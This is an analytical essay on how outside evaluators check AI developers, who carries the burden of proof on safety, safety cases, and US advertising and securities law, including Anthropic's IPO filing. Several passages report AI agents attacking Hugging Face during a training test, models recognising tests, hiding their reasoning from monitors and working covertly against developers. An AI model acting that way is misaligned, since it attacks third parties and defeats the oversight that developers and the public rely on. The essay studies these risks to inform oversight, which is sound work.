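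When a developer and a contractor prepare such a test together, each can assume that the other has closed the connection. Their contract should therefore say who must check the connection before the test and who must monitor the traffic during it. Without those terms, if the two sides blame each other, an outsider has little basis for judging who was responsible.

Evaluators also hold confidential information that attackers want. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reasonably cite such incidents to justify limiting what evaluators may take away, but the theft of a key to public models is a weak argument against letting evaluators read records on the developer's premises.

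### The September pledges

OpenAI promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer to embed outside evaluators, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Neither promise settled who would control what the evaluators published. Ten days later, OpenAI set out the principles it wanted assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. For other findings, such as a model that deceives its users, a long delay would mainly benefit the company, since customers would keep using the model without knowing about the deception.

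Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), Anthropic had no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. These terms are compatible, because Anthropic can require sensitive details to be removed but cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusion.

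Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was talking to Hugging Face. It wants evaluators that own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Readers can judge its choices by this standard. For Accenture, they would need to know what other business it does with Anthropic, since consulting firms sell many services.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

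OpenAI had not yet signed its own agreements when the public learned that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

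Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In a public letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

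OpenAI rejected their explanation. It said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that an investigation had found the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says the company gave no specific reasons. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post sympathetic to the researchers, reports that unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

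The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, which policy they broke or what the further breach was. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee might break a genuine rule and a company might enforce it more strictly against a critic. OpenAI has a good reason to keep personnel files private, but it also benefits from a charge too vague to disprove. It could ask someone both sides trust to examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion.

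The uncertainty is bad for outside checks regardless of who is right, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn which records to request. A written list of what employees may discuss would protect them as well as the company's secrets.

### What OpenAI signed in November

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had promised on 9 October to announce such contracts within weeks, and it did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November.

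OpenAI gave Transluce narrower access than Altman's promise had suggested. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests of deception and manipulation. They take no payment, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

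Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because an internal model drove the Hugging Face attack. Under the same rule, Wijk and colleagues would have had to leave out about 95% of the agents. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of the organisation being examined.

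Under Apollo's longer agreement, six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule prevents an employee's mistaken remark from appearing as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report when there is no other evidence for it.

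The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

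| Check | People and time | What they can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | OpenAI can redact; authors can warn of important cuts |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | 2 people, 3 weeks | Code, documents, some staff | Broad summary only; authors cannot disclose cuts |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, from October | Employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
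| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, from December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Critics thought the terms were too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself describes METR's assessment as less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a reason to be harsh, but readers can check that description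 in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which makes it more believable that OpenAI is starting gradually. Zvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. This is hard to dispute in Transluce's case, because Transluce says it lacks the access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that, according to Zvi, does not require employee-like access.

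 He finds OpenAI's claim about the Accord plausible, but is troubled that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise alongside it.

### Small evaluators, large developers

Evaluators have far less money than the companies they assess. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, or about $71 million every 19 hours.

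METR could have paid for the $400,000 of credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation. But if the same three researchers used credits at that rate every weekday for four months, they would use nearly $6 million worth, about a twelfth of what METR had raised. An evaluator that refused free credits could therefore afford only a few long investigations at a time.

Outside evaluators would still depend on developers even with more donations. Wijk and colleagues needed a tenfold increase in their usage limit, the removal of filters and a better set of transcripts, all of which only OpenAI could provide.

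Staff are also scarce. METR has agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and the Anthropic team alone takes six people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Her company may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but the six days at OpenAI support her point, because the researchers had more records than they could read and had to rely on a model they knew to be unreliable.

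## How much proof a decision needs, and who should supply it

Two people can read the same report about an AI model, agree on how likely it is to be true, and still reasonably make different decisions, because how sure each needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake.

Anybody deciding whether to act on a claim can go wrong in two ways. They can act on a false claim and waste money, or ignore a true one and suffer the harm. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of acting wrongly, and B the cost of wrongly failing to act. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × B. Acting is the better choice when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

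p > A ÷ (A + B)

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can take over servers through a flaw in a popular email program. A reader gave this a 10% chance beforehand and considers the report three times as likely if the flaw is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now put the chance at 25%.

The program's maintainer can rewrite the suspect code immediately or wait for the next scheduled release. Rushing wastes $30,000 in extra work and disruption if the flaw isn't real, and waiting costs users $170,000 if it is. Patching early is therefore the better choice when the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 30,000 ÷ 200,000, or 15%. The report raised that probability from 10% to above 15%, so the maintainer should now patch early.

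A company that uses the program is considering a one-year contract for the developer's security service, at $600,000. If the danger isn't real, the company wastes the whole fee. If the danger is real, not signing will leave it $400,000 worse off than signing. It should therefore sign only if the probability that the danger is real is above 60%. The evidence in the developer's report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the probability from 10% to only 25%, so the company should not sign. Raising it from 10% to 60% would take evidence 13.5 times as likely if the claim is true.

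The company can also negotiate different terms instead of waiting for better evidence. If the developer let it cancel early for a total cost of $50,000, the threshold would fall to 11%, and signing would make sense. A developer that is confident in its warning should expect such a clause to cost it little.

The same formula applies to safety claims. If a hospital would lose $9 million by buying an unsafe chatbot and $1 million by turning away a safe one, it should buy only when it is at least 90% sure that the chatbot is safe. To stop the purchase, a critic needs to show only that the chance of danger is more than 10%. A salesman who tells the hospital that nobody has proved the chatbot dangerous is applying a standard that favors him over the hospital.

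For the largest harms, the threshold is very low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If delaying a model costs $1 billion and releasing it might cause $200 billion in harm, a delay is worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeds about 0.5%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, and with a threshold this low, almost any alarming story could justify almost any delay. Looking for a cheaper precaution, such as a limited release, often makes more sense than arguing over whether the chance is 0.3% or 0.8%.

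### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

One working demonstration can establish that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model writes an attack that takes over a test machine, anyone with the attack can run it again, and earlier failures don't disprove the ability, however many there were.

A demonstration proves only that a model can do what was demonstrated. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can build working attacks of every severity on many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A single break-in to a neglected server would not prove either ability.

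No number of passed tests can prove that an ability or a fault is absent, because the next test might reveal it. Tests can only limit how common a fault is likely to be. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level. For small f, that rate is very close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

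After 300 tests without a failure, the model could still fail about 1% of the time, since a model with that failure rate would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. If customers send a million similar requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

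The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same 30 requests give much less assurance than 300 different requests. If the tests are all in English, they set no limit for requests in Hindi.

The result is weaker still if the model recognises tests. Suppose it behaves well in 270 of the 300 tests because it notices they are artificial. Only the other 30 are then evidence of how it behaves with customers, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting "blocking thresholds" for it. This would help, but a model may recognise a test without revealing it in what it writes.

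Adversaries cause a different problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. The model has a 97% chance of passing 300 random tests. But an attacker whose program tries 30,000 phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and share it. The failure rate measured before release is a poor guide to the rate afterward. So developers hire red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but a red team that finds nothing may have been less persistent than a criminal. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that such limits can undermine the validity of developers' safety assessments.

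### Treating an unproven danger as real

Many developers' safety policies consist of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea and encouraged companies to adopt it, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if they aren't ready. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be dangerous can still agree on such a rule.

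The rule doesn't cover cases where nobody can tell whether the model has the capability. If someone must prove that it does, the developer can proceed without the protections. In some of these cases, OpenAI has applied the protections without that proof.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product OpenAI classified as "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

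OpenAI did something similar a year later with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, work on Astra could have continued for another 25 days under weaker controls.

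As a capability claim, "cannot rule out" is very weak. A company could use the phrase whether it thought the chance was 2% or 60%, and no later test could prove the claim wrong. The phrase also makes the model sound powerful, which helps sell it. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI took the possibility seriously, because the company gave up working time for it.

In both cases OpenAI placed the burden of proof on the claim of safety, but it decided for itself whether that burden had been met. It wrote the definitions of High and Critical, which include words open to interpretation, such as "many" and "hardened". Under its policy, an internal group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. In August, OpenAI also paused its largest training run until it had more evidence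 that the model was aligned, then restarted it later that month based on its own assessment.

Kasirzadeh's analysis, which dealt mainly with the first version of Anthropic's policy, found that developers' numerical thresholds lacked rigorous justification. She also wanted a way to hold developers accountable for false negatives, that is, for classifying a dangerous model as safe. A precautionary rule reduces false negatives only when the company is willing to admit it is unsure.

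### How a safety case works

Once a developer stops arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to argue that its safeguards work. It can do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system does not pose unacceptable risks. The proposal does not cover companies that only build products on those models.

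A safety case begins with a claim, and its argument explains why the evidence supports that claim. Its writers should also search for defeaters, which are facts that would break the argument even if all the evidence were accurate. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant to book appointments, and the supplier claims that it will never reveal one patient's records to another. The supplier argues that the assistant can't reveal what it can't obtain:

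| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open only the records of the patient who has logged in | A review of the code, and 600 blocked attempts to open other records | Some parents and adult children share a login | Require separate logins |
| It keeps nothing from earlier conversations | An inspection of its memory after 200 conversations | The supplier stores conversations to train later models | Forbid this in the contract and check the settings |
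| It will stay as it was when tested | The supplier's description of its update process | Updates install automatically | Fix the version and review each update |

Much of this argument holds even if the model misbehaves, because a database that blocks access to other patients' records still protects them. Six hundred tests without a failure would, on their own, still allow for a failure rate of 0.5%. If the hospital can't require separate logins, the supplier has to narrow the claim to patients who don't share a login.

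A real example comes from Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which the company describes as complementing its safety cases. In Zvi's account, Apollo will test four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

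The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a search of the records that finds no attempts is much less reassuring if a model can hide its reasoning. Evidence that training had taught a model to leave things out of its written reasoning would weaken both claims. OpenAI tries to prevent models from learning this through guidelines that keep the automatic graders used in training from seeing the model's reasoning.

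Long arguments are also more fragile than they look. A reader who is 95% sure of each of ten independent, necessary steps should be only about 60% sure of the whole case. A decision that risks large harm requires much more confidence than that. Anthropic's researchers, who have published sketches of safety cases, think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. They would ideally like a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and expect a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

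### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, long before any customer could use the model behind most of those agents. A safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent such an attack.

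A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will align the model, contain it in an isolated environment and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
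4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly found security hole, the company pauses every affected run. A run also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

This is far more demanding than a promise to train models responsibly. The individual vetoes put the burden of proof on the training team, because any one unconvinced leader can stop the run. But all those leaders work for a company that loses money when training stops. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a document that falls well short of one could still satisfy the guidelines. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company uses or sells the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews before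 each stage from training to release, with the company's own bodies still making the decisions.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a blocked escape is evidence that the model is unsafe, even if it is also evidence that the safeguard works. He is uneasy about lists of known risks because a team can deal with every item and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

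### The Nimrod objection

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated at the British government's request, concluded in his 2009 review that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

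AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A team that has trained five models without a disaster may treat the document for the sixth as a formality, even though the sixth model may be the first capable of causing one. The team also wants its training run to go ahead, so it will tend to look for evidence that supports the case.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. OpenAI's dissent report serves a similar purpose by making one person responsible for finding faults. This will work only if that person can be blunt without fear. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, whatever the reasons, may have made employees less confident of this.

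Defenders can also point out that engineers who write no safety case still make assumptions. Writing those assumptions down lets outsiders challenge them and, after an accident, helps investigators see who assumed what. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* for using safety cases in AI because they can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but accept that important questions about method remain open. Until researchers settle those questions, a regulator would be wise to treat a safety case as a list of things to check, and could start with the defeaters that the developer dismissed most quickly.

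### Should developers carry the burden by default?

The main argument for giving developers the burden of proof is that they have the evidence. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would gain by keeping its records secret and by not running tests that might turn out badly. If the developer carries the burden, missing evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run the tests and show the results.

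Developers also don't bear the full cost of their mistakes. Take the earlier example, in which a delay costs $1 billion and a release might cause $200 billion in harm. A developer worth $9 billion can't lose more than that, so if it considered only its own losses, it would delay only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%. Everybody else would want it to delay if the chance exceeded 0.5%. Even a developer that is honest about the evidence could therefore take a risk 20 times too large.

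Zvi quotes Sean Heelan's view that a developer should train a model only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the developer's problem. Zvi would accept some risk of interference if the company could easily afford to pay for the possible damage and did pay. He thinks the case could be very different when the damage has no limit. This distinction is sensible and follows from the arithmetic above, because a developer that will pay for all the harm it causes has the same threshold as everybody else.

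The most serious objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban. Delays also cause harm that is harder to see. A hospital that never gets a useful diagnostic tool can't name the patients it would have saved, and defenders waiting for a security model may leave flaws open that attackers find by other means. The burden would also favour large companies. If a regulator required a failure rate below one in a million, and showing this took three million tests at $10 each, the testing would cost $30 million, which OpenAI could afford and a new company probably could not.

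These are good arguments against demanding certainty or applying the same burden to every product, but they are much weaker against a standard that rises with the possible harm. A company selling a photo-sorting tool should not need a safety case. But if a developer can't rule out that its model could cause severe harm, it seems reasonable to require the developer to explain why its safeguards are good enough, and to keep the model restricted if the explanation fails.

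OpenAI has been more willing to accept a duty to supply evidence than to let outsiders stop a model when the evidence falls short. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes the company's plan for a US law that would require developers of the most capable models to submit to evaluation by CAISI, a government testing centre. CAISI's role would be only to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend its proposed international standards as a system for licensing or approving models either. Under such rules, if CAISI's tests were inconclusive, the developer could still release the model, and the public would bear the risk.

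There are reasonable arguments for limiting the government's role. An agency that can block models might favour politically connected companies, or refuse nearly everything because officials get blamed for disasters but seldom for delays. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, supports open testing by a civilian agency because he fears that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice. But a company that stands to earn billions from a release also has a conflict of interest in judging whether its model is safe.

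By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for more proof. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass certain levels of capability. The standards' effect will depend on whether anyone outside the company can declare that a demonstration has failed.

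## What the law makes AI developers prove

In the United States, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without first proving to any government body that the model is safe. But when the developer makes claims about the model to customers, investors or state officials, the law often requires it to have evidence for those claims. How much evidence it needs depends on the audience.

### Evidence before the advertisement

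The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Lawyers call that basis substantiation. The rule goes back to a 1972 case about the drug company Pfizer, which had advertised that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in sensitive skin. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the FTC concluded that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works. A manufacturer can test its product once for all buyers, who would otherwise each have to test it themselves or buy it without knowing whether it works.

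A company can break this rule even if its claim is true. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, explains that the FTC's warning applied whether or not the product performed as advertised. Suppose a developer that has never measured its chatbot's refusal rate advertises that the chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a later test confirms the figure. The developer still had no reasonable basis for the claim when it published the advertisement.

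The FTC decides case by case how much evidence is enough. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- how easily the company could obtain the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

Suppose a developer advertises that its homework chatbot for children refuses 99% of requests for help with buying drugs. The claim is specific, it concerns safety, and a false one could lead to a child's death, so the developer should need strong evidence. A truthful claim would be useful to parents, and requiring very expensive proof could discourage companies from making it, which is a reason for some leniency. But sending a chatbot several thousand requests is cheap. Experts would probably also expect tests with long conversations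 and teenage slang. The same company would need much less evidence to advertise that the chatbot makes homework more fun.

Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, a company whose advertisement mentions or implies a certain kind of evidence must have that evidence. A developer that writes "independent tests show" therefore needs independent tests, and good results from its own staff are not enough.

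The rule does not cover puffery, which is exaggeration or opinion that ordinary customers don't take seriously. The FTC (1983) explained in its policy statement on deception that it generally does not bring cases over such statements. "The friendliest AI on Earth" is puffery, while "refuses 99% of harmful requests" is an objective claim. "Our safest model yet" is harder to classify, because a customer could reasonably take it to mean that the company has compared the model with its earlier ones. The exception is sensible, but it gives a company with weak evidence a reason to be vague.

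If a substantiation case goes to court, the advertiser generally has to identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to prove that this evidence was inadequate. The FTC loses if the judge can't decide whether the evidence was good enough.

### Workado and Evolv

Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found it only 53% accurate. Workado had also said that developers built the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

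The difference between 98% and 53% accuracy matters a great deal to a customer. Suppose an editor believes that AI wrote 10% of the blog posts she receives, and the tool is equally accurate on human and AI writing. If the tool is 98% accurate, a post it flags has an 84% chance of being AI-written. If it is 53% accurate, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% she assumed before using it.

Under the FTC's 2025 final order, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of such a tool unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It also had to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order included no fine. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) warns that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, but that companies will probably need information about how they trained and tested the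 model. The law firm advises companies facing such cases, so it benefits if they take the warning seriously. But the Workado case supports the warning, because even an honestly reported score on academic essays would not have been a reasonable basis for a claim about all writing.

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, advertising that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and raised alarms over ordinary belongings. In October 2022, a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a school and stabbed another student with it. According to the complaint, the school then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

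Each of Evolv's two claims was easy to satisfy on its own. A scanner could catch every weapon by raising an alarm for everyone, or ignore every laptop by never raising one. Schools were paying for a machine that caught weapons and ignored laptops. In a school of 2,000 students, a 50% false alarm rate would mean about 1,000 needless searches every morning.

Evolv settled without paying a fine. The order bans unsupported claims about the scanners' accuracy, false alarms, speed and labour costs. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. That requirement probably hurt the company more than the ban, because it put some of Evolv's income at risk.

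Neither order imposed a fine for the original claims. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek a fine if the company breaks a final order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation. A developer that expects only an order to stop has much less reason to be careful the first time than one that expects a fine.

### False claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, brought its first cases about exaggerated AI claims against two small investment advisers in March 2024. One of them, Delphia, had claimed that its AI used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia had not used the data this way. Delphia had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims for about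 two more years. It paid $225,000.

Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid a $175,000 penalty. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers closely resembles the FTC's rule on substantiation, because it requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can support a factual claim if the SEC asks.

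These were easy cases because Delphia knew whether it was using the data and the SEC did not need to judge the quality of a model. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had misled investors about the chance of its model escaping control, because even the developer might not know how likely that was.

The strictest rules apply to companies selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. They must show that the statement was false or misleading, but they usually don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

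Directors and the banks managing the sale can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This gives the banks a reason to check a developer's claims, although they earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead.

A company can't avoid these rules by writing "we believe". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If a developer writes that it believes its safeguards are adequate, an investor may reasonably assume that it has tested them. Courts have also let investors sue companies for describing a harm as something that might happen when it had already happened.

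### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. The cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff still review such filings, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that they may ask a company to substantiate claims about its business. Anthropic made five confidential amendments before the public filing, though the SEC may not have prompted every change. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders should be able to see which claims its staff challenged.

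Anthropic has admitted in several statements that it can't prove enough about safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company wrote that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The company also warned that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

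Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that dangers such as extinction appear alongside the usual business warnings. Both kinds of warning serve the same legal purpose in a prospectus. Securities law requires Anthropic to tell investors about a serious danger, but not to remove it. A company could fully comply by accurately describing a model that no careful regulator would allow it to release.

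Anthropic left its spending on safety research out of the draft, according to Wang and Soni. It had separately reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. That figure is of some use, but a single week chosen by the company may be unrepresentative. An annual total would be easy to publish and more informative for investors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to pace the company's training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would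 not bend to business or political pressure. His promise sounds stronger than the filing, from which Zvi concluded that Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. The two are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would delay a model it considered unsafe.

The promise is also harder to enforce than a statement in the prospectus. Investors suing over it would normally have to use the general rule against securities fraud, which requires them to show that Anthropic deceived them knowingly or recklessly. They would need evidence that the company never really intended to keep the promise, not just that it later broke it.

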